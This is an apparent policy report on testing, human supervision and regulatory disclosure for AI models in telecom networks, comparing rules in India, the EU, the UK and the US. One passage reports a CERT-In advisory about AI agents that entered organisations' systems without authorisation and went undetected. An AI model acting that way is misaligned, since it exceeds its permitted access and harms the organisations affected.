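- **Emergency calls completed:** the share of test calls that reach the right answering centre with the caller's location.

The operator needs separate minimums for ordinary traffic and emergency calls. A fallback that keeps 98% of ordinary traffic but loses one of 50 emergency test calls needs fixing. Testers should arrange these calls with the answering centre in advance so that they don't delay real ones.

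Engineers need to inject 59 faults without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the protections catch at least 95% of unsafe actions. The faults also have to resemble the ones that occur in practice, because freezing the same counter 59 times is little evidence that the protections would work during a storm.

Most of these tests should run in a laboratory first, then in one district during an hour of low traffic. The staff on duty shouldn't always know the time of a test, because people who expect an alarm respond to it faster.

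### Can people supervise the automation?

An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 600 decisions in the minute an engineer might need to read an alarm. Even a RIC is too slow for some radio decisions, because sending data to an outside controller and back can take longer than the time available (*Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, 2026).

The fallback for such fast loops has to be automatic because engineers can't react in time. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes software for applications that run inside the base station. If one of them fails, the fallback starts within the current radio slot, which typically lasts a millisecond or less, and a counter records the reason. Engineers can use these counters later to decide whether to remove the application.

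Slower control loops leave time for human approval, but research on automation gives reasons to doubt how well such approval works. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the hardest cases, while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. It also notes that people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.

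Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this kind of supervision in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If a model has worked well for months, operators may therefore be watching it less closely when it first has to handle a storm. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found the problem among experts as well as beginners.

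Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures without help from the automation. Network engineers may remember how to enter a command but struggle to work out which one to use.

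These studies involved pilots and laboratory volunteers, so they don't show how often telecom engineers miss a model's errors. An operator can measure this by mixing known bad changes into the proposals that engineers review and counting how many they reject. The software must block those changes from reaching the network even if somebody approves them. Seeing bad proposals regularly may also keep reviewers more alert, because the system no longer appears always right.

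Engineers can keep in practice by diagnosing faults without the model and by running a district on its fallback for a few hours at a time. But they can't do all of the model's work. If a full stadium needs thousands of settings adjusted many times a minute, the fallback has to be simpler automation, with engineers deciding when the model is fit to return.

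## What must operators already show to regulators?

Telecom operators must give regulators a lot of information about outages but very little about the AI models that might cause them. In India, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, no rule in force in late 2026 appears to require operators to routinely submit robustness tests of their network models. India's telecom regulator has proposed new duties, and the main new EU duties start in December 2027.

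Regulators can ask for four kinds of record. An operator that owes one of them doesn't necessarily owe the others.

| Record | What it contains | Invented example for the cell-sleep rApp |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment framework | The operator's method for classifying, testing, monitoring and approving models | "We test every version on storms left out of its training data" |
| Test results | How one version performed | "Version 12 woke all cells in time in 58 of 60 simulated storms" |
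| Model inventory | Which models exist and what they do | "Version 12 controls cells at 4,000 sites" |
| Incident report | What went wrong, and for whom | "Version 12 left a valley without service for three hours" |

Suppose the valley in the last row has 2,000 inhabitants and one of them couldn't call an ambulance. Whether a regulator would hear about it depends on the country.

### India: what TRAI has proposed

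On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services. Rediff's *TRAI Unveils Draft AI Framework For Telecom Sector* (2026) reports that they would apply to every licensed or authorised operator that uses AI or intends to. TRAI names drift, bias and adversarial attacks as threats to the network's resilience.

Each operator would need an AI policy approved by its board. It would have to file the policy and any amendment with TRAI within seven working days of each taking effect, according to Mint's *Trai proposes mandatory AI policies, incident reporting for telcos*. Since the policy would already be in effect, the operator wouldn't be asking TRAI for permission.

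The policy is the closest thing in the draft to an assessment framework. Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures* lists what the policy must cover: risk ratings, approval of systems, grading of incidents, human oversight, data handling and complaints. The list doesn't include test methods or pass marks, so an operator could file a complete policy without telling TRAI which storms it simulates or how large a drop in performance it accepts.

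Operators would sort their AI systems into high, medium and low risk by importance to the network, financial and operational effects, and possible effects on consumers. A designated officer would approve each system. Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) notes that the draft largely leaves the sorting to each operator, so two companies could classify the same product differently. One might rate the cell-sleep rApp medium risk because it saves electricity, and another might rate it high risk because it can cut off emergency callers.

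The inventory would list active, inactive and decommissioned systems, each with its source, purpose and risk class. Operators couldn't use an unlisted system. Listing decommissioned systems would help investigators work out what was running during an outage, but only if the operator also recorded versions and dates, which are not among the required details. According to published accounts of the draft, operators would keep the inventory rather than file it. These accounts mention no transition period, so an operator that overlooked a model inside a base station could be barred from using it on the day the guidelines take effect.

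Before deploying or modifying a system, operators would have to assess its accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness, human oversight and resistance to drift. The accounts mention no minimum score and no duty to send TRAI the results. If monthly retraining counts as a modification, an operator with 50 models retrained monthly would need 600 assessments a year; otherwise, a model could change completely through retraining without being reassessed.

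A governance and safety committee, with members from network operations and other departments, would review the deployed systems at least once every financial year, and more often when necessary. Its head, a senior executive, would have to make sure faulty systems are corrected or withdrawn.

### Incidents, vendors and the draft's legal force

TRAI proposes four levels of incident severity: critical, high, moderate and low. Operators would record all incidents in a central database and report the critical and high ones to TRAI. Hindustan Times mentions major malfunctions and repeated failures as reportable, and says TRAI may use the reports for advisories and risk assessment. The database would also include incidents during testing, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026). Operators would therefore record a dangerous sleep command that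 engineers caught in the laboratory, but they might not report it to TRAI.

The operator would probably report the valley failure to TRAI if it gave the failure one of the two highest grades. TRAI has not yet set the deadline or format for these reports. Customers who report harm from AI would get an answer within a "reasonable" time, which the draft does not define.

Operators can report only the incidents they detect. Soumyarendra Barik describes a 15 October 2026 advisory from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, about AI agents that had entered Indian organisations' systems without authorisation. None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions. The AI developers found them in their own reviews and told the government.

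The clause with the widest commercial effect would make operators responsible for all the AI they use, including systems they buy. Before buying a system, they would have to examine the supplier's credibility, the system's limitations and the quality of its training data. Suppliers would have to disclose AI embedded in their equipment, and contracts would have to include audit and inspection rights. Legal 500 expects conflicts over trade secrets and over audits of systems hosted outside India. The draft places its duties on operators, so they would still have to meet them if a supplier refused to cooperate.

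None of this is binding yet. TRAI extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 27 November to 4 December at the request of some stakeholders, TelecomTalk reports. Even the final version may be hard to enforce. The draft sets no penalties of its own, according to Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), and TRAI's press release doesn't identify the legal provision behind it. Satya N. Gupta, a former principal adviser at TRAI, told Mint that the guidelines are closer to a code of conduct than to a mandate. The draft's repeated use of "shall" suggests something stronger, but Hindustan Times reports that TRAI would leave violations to be handled under other laws. TRAI could make the duties binding by having them written into licence conditions.

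### India's other rules and standards

India's 2024 telecom cyber security rules already require operators to report security incidents to the central government within six hours. A sleep command that goes wrong may not count as a security incident if no attacker was involved. Legal 500 notes that TRAI's draft doesn't explain how the incident reports it proposes would fit with these rules.

Operators must also share the phone numbers that their AI systems flag as likely sources of spam, under binding anti-spam regulations notified on 18 September 2026 (Khaitan & Co, *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Regulations*, 2026). If the systems flag five or more numbers belonging to one sender within ten days, an investigation follows. Three customer complaints, instead of the usual five, can then be enough for action if the AI results support them. A false alarm can therefore have legal consequences, though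 senders can contest a wrong identification. Sharing the flagged numbers does not show how often the systems are right.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Indian telecom department, writes standards that could add detail to TRAI's general duties. TEC 57090:2025 provides a schema for AI incident databases (the fields each record should contain) and a taxonomy (the categories for sorting incidents). Without a shared taxonomy, operators may file the same mistake under different headings, and nobody can add up the cases. The standard was notified in April 2026. TRAI's draft refers to it but would also accept an equivalent taxonomy, so operators' records could still fail to match.

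The draft refers to another TEC standard, 57050:2023, for fairness. TEC announced in 2024 that it would write a robustness standard, but Legal 500's summary of the draft mentions no such standard. If the draft doesn't refer to one, operators would have to choose their own robustness tests, and TRAI would struggle to compare the results even if it asked for them.

CERT-In's AI security auditing guidelines, published on 4 November 2026, are more specific. Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) describes eight risk factors, including autonomy, scale and reversibility, each scored from one to four. The scores place a system in one of four tiers:

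| Tier | Assurance |
|---|---|
| 1, Low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| 2, Moderate | More formal documentation and an independent audit at least once a year |
| 3, High | Fuller risk assessment, independent audit and security testing |
| 4, Critical | The most intensive checks, including continuous monitoring |

The operator has to score the risk as it would be without safeguards, and missing information, including anything a vendor hasn't disclosed, doesn't justify a low score. Some properties can raise the tier regardless of the total score, such as privileged access to live systems or the lack of a reliable way to stop the system or return it to a safe state. An rApp that changes settings across a region might well count as having privileged access.

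The guidelines exclude automation that follows fixed rules and uses no statistical learning. If the algorithm that lowered Rogers' risk rating before its 2022 outage was just a formula, the guidelines would not cover it. The guidelines also give no starting date, and it is unclear whether every provision is enforceable.

### European Union: which network models are high-risk?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, takes its list of such infrastructure from an EU directive on critical entities, and that list includes public telecom networks. A mobile network therefore counts as critical digital infrastructure, but it is much less clear which of its AI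 models are safety components.

According to the recital, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but isn't necessary for the system to function. Its examples include water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't qualify.

Many optimisation models would fail this test because their purpose is to save energy or speed up downloads, not to protect anyone. Under the condition about necessity, the more a network depends on a model, the easier it is to argue that the model isn't a safety component. An operator could argue this about an xApp that decides which phones may transmit, even though its failure could cut off service to a whole district.

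Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives good grounds for a broader reading. It also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it. Under this broader definition, a model that can switch off a valley's only cell appears to be a safety component, whatever its designers intended it to do. The table applies both texts to five possible systems, but its classifications are interpretations rather than rulings.

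| Model | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection in a core-network building | High-risk | Very close to the recital's own example |
| Detection of intruders in the core's software | Not high-risk | Only for cybersecurity |
| Sharing out radio capacity on an ordinary evening | Probably not high-risk | Improves service and may be necessary for the network to function |
| Putting cells to sleep | Disputed | Saves energy, but an error can block emergency calls |
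| Protecting emergency calls during congestion | Probably high-risk | Its purpose is people's safety |

Operators could reduce the uncertainty by using ordinary code to prevent the cell-sleep model from controlling any cell needed for emergency coverage. It would then be much harder to argue that the model's failure endangers people.

Some systems on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A provider that considers its system exempt must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to the authorities if they ask.

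### What the EU will require from 2 December 2027

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, rather than the original date of 2 August 2026. Systems already in service by then are covered only once their design changes significantly, and it is again unclear whether retraining counts as such a change.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. The provider is usually the vendor, but an operator that builds its own model counts as the provider. Providers must set up risk management, test the system and keep technical documentation, including test results, for ten years. They must give this documentation to national authorities on request. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside certifier and registers the system in its own country instead of in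 the EU's central database.

An operator that buys a high-risk system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The instructions must state the level of robustness the provider tested and the known circumstances that could reduce it. A company that breaks the main high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

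### How robust is robust enough?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning must be protected against feedback loops. Where appropriate, high-risk systems must also have measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

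This covers most of the ways in which a network model can fail, but it contains no number and no test. *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on assessing robustness under the Act, argues that both the definition and the assessment methods are underspecified, so providers have little guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. It also argues that robustness depends on which part of the system's performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates.

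For example, one provider of the cell-sleep rApp could show that 1% random noise in the load counters never changes the model's decisions and call it robust. Another could remove a fifth of the counters in a simulated storm and measure how many emergency calls fail. Both could claim to have tested robustness under Article 15, but only the second test would give the valley's inhabitants useful information.

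A defender of the Act could argue that one law can't set thresholds for fire alarms, telecom networks and water pumps, and that detailed numbers would quickly become outdated. *Lost in Vagueness* accepts the need for general rules and proposes adding standards for particular sectors and a shared collection of methods that providers can update.

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are responsible for the standards supporting the Act, including the drafts prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The work ran late, and the European Commission gave the delay as a reason when it proposed in November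 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks offers useful methods, but operators can't fill the gap simply by following it, because an international standard doesn't by itself create this presumption.

ETSI's EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal. These include tracking models and data, testing, and monitoring a system's behaviour. The standard is voluntary. It deals with security, so an operator could follow it fully and still have a model that fails in unusual conditions such as a storm.

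### Reporting incidents in the EU

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health

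These are the latest permitted dates. The provider must report sooner if it has established a likely link to the AI system, and it may send an incomplete report first.

The ten-day limit would apply if the cell-sleep model counts as high-risk and the patient in the valley died because the ambulance call failed. If the patient recovered without serious harm, there might be nothing to report, because service came back after three hours and the disruption is hard to call irreversible. Requiring a disruption to be irreversible could also exclude much larger failures, since engineers eventually repair almost every outage.

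Another exception in Article 73 could matter even more for operators that build their own models. It limits a provider's reports to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Telecom operators have reporting duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, but whether those duties are equivalent is a legal question.

NIS2 already applies through national laws. After a significant incident, an operator has to send the national cybersecurity response team or another competent authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Severe disruption to a service can make an incident significant, whether or not AI was involved. The final report has to include the likely root cause. If a model was the cause, a careful investigator would name it there,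 although the directive doesn't specifically require this.

### United Kingdom: evidence on demand

The British rules can cover a faulty AI model even though they don't mention AI. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, whether or not an attacker caused it. Operators must identify, reduce and prepare for the risks of such compromises, and regulations from 2022 also require yearly risk reviews and suitable testing. An operator that lets a model switch off cells therefore already has a legal reason to test it.

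The Telecommunications Security Code of Practice explains how larger operators can meet these duties. The government issued it in 2022 and consulted on a revised version in 2025. The 2022 edition has no chapter on AI, but it calls for stronger protection for systems that oversee critical parts of the network, and a platform that hosts rApps could easily be one of them. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an operator to explain why it didn't follow the code and must take the code into account when judging compliance.

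Operators don't have to routinely send Ofcom their assessment frameworks, test results or model inventories. But Ofcom can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises and order an operator to carry out tests. These powers would let it ask for the storm tests of a particular version of a model, but it would have to know enough to ask for them. Ofcom can fine operators up to 10% of turnover for breaching their security duties and up to £10 million for withholding information.

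Operators must tell Ofcom about compromises with a significant effect as soon as reasonably practicable. Under the Act, significance depends on how long the effect lasted, how many people it reached, the size and location of the area, and how much it disrupted their activities. The valley failure affects few people but has serious consequences, so the operator would have to judge whether the effect was significant.

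Ofcom does not need a rule on AI to punish failures of this kind. In 2024, it fined BT £17.5 million over a 2023 fault that stopped nearly 14,000 emergency calls. A configuration error in a file caused the fault, and BT was badly prepared to respond. The same duties would have applied if a model had written the file.

### United States: reports after the outage

The FCC has detailed rules on reporting outages but no comparable filing requirement for network models. When a mobile operator discovers a reportable outage, it must notify the FCC within 120 minutes, send an initial report within 72 hours and send a final one within 30 days. The FCC treats the reports as confidential by default.

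Whether an operator must report an outage depends largely on its size. The valley failure totaled 360,000 user-minutes, well below the mobile threshold of 900,000, so the operator probably wouldn't have to report it, even though an emergency call failed.

The rules focus on voice service and access to 911, so they generally don't cover a failure that stops only mobile internet. They also don't cover wrong decisions that cause no outage. If the cell-sleep model issued 50 commands to switch off a hospital's cell and a hard limit blocked them all, the FCC would receive no report.

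The FCC can learn much more once it investigates, as its detailed account of the 2024 AT&T outage shows, but by then the failure has reached customers.

### A voluntary text from five countries

Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Global Coalition on Telecommunications in 2023 to coordinate their telecom policies. Its AI principles for the sector give governments and operators a common reference, but they are voluntary, so operators have no legal duty to follow them or to report on whether they do.

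The table compares the main rules. "On request" means that the authority has to ask first.

| Rule | Assessment framework | Test results | Model inventory | Incident reports | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: TRAI draft | AI policy to TRAI within 7 working days of taking effect | Assessment before deployment or modification; no reported duty to file it | Operator keeps it; no reported duty to file it | Critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI; deadline not set | No, and future enforcement is unclear |
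| India: telecom cyber security rules | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty | Security incidents to the government within 6 hours | Yes |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems only | Provider's documentation to national authorities, on request | Part of the same documentation, on request | Registration of each system at national level | Provider to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, with exceptions | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
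| EU: NIS2 | Security policies, on request | Evidence of security measures, on request | No AI-specific duty | Significant incidents to national authorities: 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Yes, through national laws |
| UK: telecom security law | To Ofcom, on request | To Ofcom, on request; Ofcom can also order tests | To Ofcom, on request | Significant compromises to Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable | Yes; operators may have to explain departures from the code |
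| US: FCC outage rules | None | None | None | Outages above set thresholds to the FCC: 120 minutes, 72 hours, 30 days | Yes |
| Five-country AI principles | None | None | None | None | No |

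## Is disclosing the assessment framework to a regulator useful?

An operator's assessment framework is probably of little use to a regulator by itself, because it shows what the operator intends to do, not whether the models work. Disclosure is much more useful if the regulator also sees which models are in use, how they performed in tests and what went wrong, and if its staff act on that information. No study appears to have measured the effect of disclosure on telecom AI, so this conclusion is based on reasoning and on similar schemes for network outages and aircraft.

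### What would count as useful?

The most valuable result of disclosure would be fewer or shorter outages. Disclosure could also help a regulator find a weakness that several operators share before it causes an outage, or write better rules because its staff have seen which tests are practical. The least valuable result is more complete records for the regulator, though these can still help investigators compare what an operator promised with what it did after an outage.

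Large outages are too rare to show quickly whether disclosure prevents them. Suppose a country has four a year, and disclosure reduces that to three. The yearly count varies by chance, so researchers would need about 55 years of records before disclosure and 55 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Regulators therefore have to judge a disclosure scheme by earlier signs, such as how many gaps their staff found and how many of those the operators fixed.

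### From a filed document to a prevented outage

Suppose an operator's framework says that engineers update the list of protected cells, which the cell-sleep model may never switch off, once a year. A member of the regulator's staff asks what happens if a neighbouring site closes in the meantime. The operator realises that a valley could come to depend on a cell that isn't on the list, and starts updating the list after every change to the network. For this to happen, several things have to go right:

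| Step | What it requires of the regulator |
|---|---|
| The operator files an honest, up-to-date description | The power to demand one and to punish false statements |
| Somebody finds the gap | Staff who understand both models and networks |
| Staff check whether other operators have the same gap | Filings that use the same headings and name suppliers and versions |
| The regulator asks for a change and warns the others | Legal authority, and a way to warn them without exposing the first operator |
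| The operator makes the change | A later check that the change works |

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding, all five succeed only about 17% of the time. The process fails at the first step if the regulator files the document without reading it.

### The case for disclosure

Operators don't bear the full cost of an outage. In an invented example, extra tests cost €1 million a year and halve a 1% yearly chance of a major outage. The outage would cost the operator €50 million in refunds, fines and lost customers, and cost everyone else €300 million. The tests save society as a whole an average of €1.75 million a year, but only €250,000 of that goes to the operator, so it has a financial reason to skip them. Disclosure would reveal that the operator had skipped the tests, but wouldn't change its incentives unless the regulator could then require the tests. Larger fines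 after outages could also change those incentives, without disclosure.

A regulator can also see dependencies between operators. Suppose three operators each accept some risk from their cell-sleep model because emergency callers can use a rival's network if their own fails. Each decision looks reasonable separately, but if all three use the same supplier's model, the same storm could disable all three networks and leave callers with no alternative. Such overlaps are plausible because, according to Legal 500, most of the AI in Indian telecom networks arrives inside equipment and software that operators buy.

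This is a strong argument for disclosure, but mainly for disclosing the model inventory. Three operators could each disclose a framework with excellent test methods, and the regulator might still not learn that they had all bought the same product. Under TRAI's draft, operators would file their AI policy but apparently keep the inventory themselves.

A regulator looking for shared weaknesses should take reports from suppliers as well as operators, because suppliers can sometimes see a shared problem too. According to Barik's *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents*, AI developers reported their agents' intrusions into Indian companies, and the authorities' preliminary assessment was that these early warnings had kept the damage relatively limited. The developers voluntarily disclosed incidents, however, not assessment methods.

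Finally, having to explain a method can expose its flaws. Agarwal and Nene cite an O-RAN Alliance example of a model that aims radio beams at phones. Its developers collect data mostly from people moving along one diagonal of a square area, then test the model on other data from the same collection. The model appears to work perfectly but may serve the rest of the square badly. An outsider could find this flaw by reading how the developers chose their test data. An internal reviewer could find it too, if the operator lets the reviewer delay a launch.

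### What outage reports to the FCC have achieved

American landline operators have had to report large outages to the FCC since 1992, and the FCC extended this duty to mobile operators in 2004. FCC staff look for patterns in the reports and discuss combined figures with an industry group, the Network Reliability Steering Committee. The industry uses what it learns to write recommended practices on topics such as backup power and separate cable routes.

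The FCC has credited this cooperation with reducing outages, but networks and equipment also changed over the same years, and there was no comparable group of operators that didn't report. The evidence from the scheme that companies will share sensitive details with a regulator is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing them prevents outages.

Good recommendations can also fail because operators ignore them. When a line of violent storms crossed the American Midwest and mid-Atlantic states in June 2012, 77 emergency call centres lost at least some of their connections, and 17 lost service completely. The FCC's report *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013) found that operators could have avoided most of these problems by following existing recommendations.

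The FCC imposes a duty that resembles disclosure of an assessment framework. Companies that route emergency calls must certify each year that they check their circuits, backup power and network monitoring, or explain what they do instead. In April 2014, before the first certificates were due, call-routing software at one company reached a preset limit and stopped assigning calls, and more than 6,600 emergency calls in seven states failed. A certificate about circuits, power and monitoring probably wouldn't have revealed that limit, because regulators design such forms around the failures they already have in mind.

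Much of this experience applies to AI, because the same companies would be reporting, often to the same regulators. But the FCC's system collects reports after an outage. To learn about a model before it fails, a regulator also needs reports of near misses, such as a forbidden sleep command that a hard limit blocked.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

An attacker could learn from a leaked framework which inputs the operator doesn't check or how far a reading can change before an alarm sounds. The model's design is especially sensitive, because the attack by Gajjar and colleagues did far more damage when their copy of the model had the same design as the original.

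The usual safeguard is to file the framework confidentially. The FCC's landline outage reports were public until 2004, when the FCC made outage reports confidential by default because of national security concerns. But confidential information can still be stolen from a regulator. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and downloaded information about companies that the British regulator Ofcom oversees, some of it confidential.

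On-site inspection offers better protection. The operator files a general description, and the regulator's staff read the sensitive parts at the operator's offices without taking copies. This makes operators harder to compare, because the staff can't put two full documents side by side, but they can still record and compare the supplier, version and test results for each model.

Together, these measures are enough to answer the objection. A sentence such as "we test every version on storms left out of its training data" would help an attacker very little. The operator can withhold the details that would help an attacker most, such as alarm thresholds and model designs.

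### Would documents replace testing?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but such a case can fail badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The contractor and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

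The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, but had become essentially a paperwork exercise. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser supported the result without checking the work properly.

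The same thing could easily happen with a network model. Months of quiet operation can persuade people that a model is safe, just as 30 years of flying persuaded people that the Nimrod was. If the operator retrains the model every month, its paperwork will also go out of date much sooner than an aircraft's. But a regulator can check claims about a model more easily than claims about an ageing aircraft, because engineers can run the model through another simulated storm without endangering anyone.

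Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the system's main risks, and have people who know the system write them. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook on the hazard-analysis method STPA, is more sceptical. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

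A regulator can check whether an operator's filed test results are reliable by repeating a sample of the tests. Suppose an operator files 200 results, 20 of which can't be reproduced. If the regulator's staff repeat 20 tests chosen at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one bad result. If only one of the 200 is bad, the chance drops to 10%. Staff should therefore always repeat the tests where a wrong result could lead to deaths, and choose the rest of the sample at random.

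Sampling is a good answer as long as the operator doesn't know in advance which tests the regulator will repeat. The regulator should also add a few scenarios of its own, since repeating the operator's tests can't reveal a storm the operator never thought of. Both require the power to order tests. Ofcom has that power, but published accounts of TRAI's draft don't mention such a power.

### Who would read it all?

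If monthly retraining counted as a modification under India's draft, four operators with 50 models each would produce 2,400 assessments a year. A specialist who read one each working day would finish about 220 a year, so the regulator would need 11 specialists just to read the assessments, without repeating any tests. They would have to understand machine learning and mobile networks, and operators and suppliers also want to hire people with those skills.

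Outside experts can fill some of the gap. Canada's regulator relied on the consultancy Xona Partners for its review of the Rogers outage. Under CERT-In's guidelines, according to Legal 500, organisations approved by CERT-In would audit moderate-risk systems every year. But having an independent adviser is not always enough, since the Nimrod had one too. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and charge the operator.

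Even with outside help, a regulator can't examine every model closely. It could realistically study a few dozen models that affect critical network functions and leave the others to the operators. It needs the inventory to choose them, because operators may put the same product in different risk classes.

### Would operators be candid?

Aviation provides the best evidence on how to encourage frank reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

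The American aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

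NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They also can't show how many accidents the system prevented. There is clearer evidence on candour from Denmark, where the number of reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds after a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes.

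Protection for individuals should work in telecoms too. Engineers are more likely to report that they trusted a model's bad advice if they don't fear dismissal. Keeping companies anonymous will be much harder. A country may have only three or four mobile operators, and if a report mentions 4,000 cells in a coastal storm, everyone in the industry will know which operator it was.

Indian proposals differ on penalties. TEC, the telecom department's technical arm, has drafted incident-reporting guidelines that prioritise learning over punishing those who report (Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*). According to Hindustan Times, TRAI could use the reports it receives for "other lawful regulatory purposes", which an operator's lawyer could reasonably read as including enforcement.

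*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes an independent ombudsman to run a national incident database. Organisations would have to report incidents involving high-risk public systems, while citizens and others could report voluntarily, and the ombudsman would anonymise the data. Each sector's regulator could still impose fines or order an operator to withdraw a system. This separation of reporting from enforcement resembles the arrangement between NASA and the FAA. The separation will encourage candour only if regulators can't use reports made to the ombudsman as evidence for those fines.

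Full immunity would go too far, because an operator could run a dangerous model, report the outage and escape any penalty. A better rule would keep the report itself out of enforcement proceedings but let the regulator act on evidence it finds elsewhere. Regulators should also punish operators for hiding a reportable incident. Protecting the report would remove some of the fear of disclosure, but operators would still worry about their reputation and customer claims.

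### Agarwal and Nene on India's reporting gap

Agarwal and Nene examined whether Indian law, as it stood before TRAI published its draft, would bring a telecom AI failure to the government's attention. Agarwal works for India's telecom department, though the paper gives personal views.

They define a telecom AI incident broadly, to include disrupted or degraded service, unauthorised access, bias or unpredictable results in automated processes, and harm to people, property or the environment, whether accidental or deliberate. One of their examples is a model that schedules software upgrades at the busiest time of day. Another is a model that restores service in the wrong order after an outage, so the people who need it most have to wait.

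Indian law covers only some of these cases. CERT-In's rules define a cyber incident broadly enough to include a complete network outage. An incident must pose a risk to security to fall under the telecom cyber security rules, and must involve a breach of personal data to fall under the data protection law. If drift makes service in one district a little worse each month, none of the three is likely to apply. Agarwal and Nene add that the existing rules focus on handling the immediate incident and do little to help others learn from it.

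They also list 27 barriers to reporting, in five groups:

- **Resources:** too little money, time or expertise.
- **Technology:** inconsistent terms, and causes that engineers struggle to identify.
- **Trust:** fear of looking incompetent, and resentment of competitors who learn from others' reports but share none of their own.
- **Law:** fear of liability, and uncertainty about privacy and competition rules.
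- **Access:** no standard place to report, and little training.

The list is plausible, but it comes mainly from research on cybersecurity and medicine. Agarwal and Nene didn't survey telecom operators, so they can't say which barriers matter most.

Agarwal and Nene's eight proposals include compulsory reports of high-risk failures, a common set of categories, and robustness checks as part of India's equipment certification. An existing body such as TEC or TRAI would run an anonymised database and could fine operators that don't report. Operators that report in good faith could receive legal protection. They suggest starting with a pilot under the provision for supervised experiments in India's 2023 telecom law.

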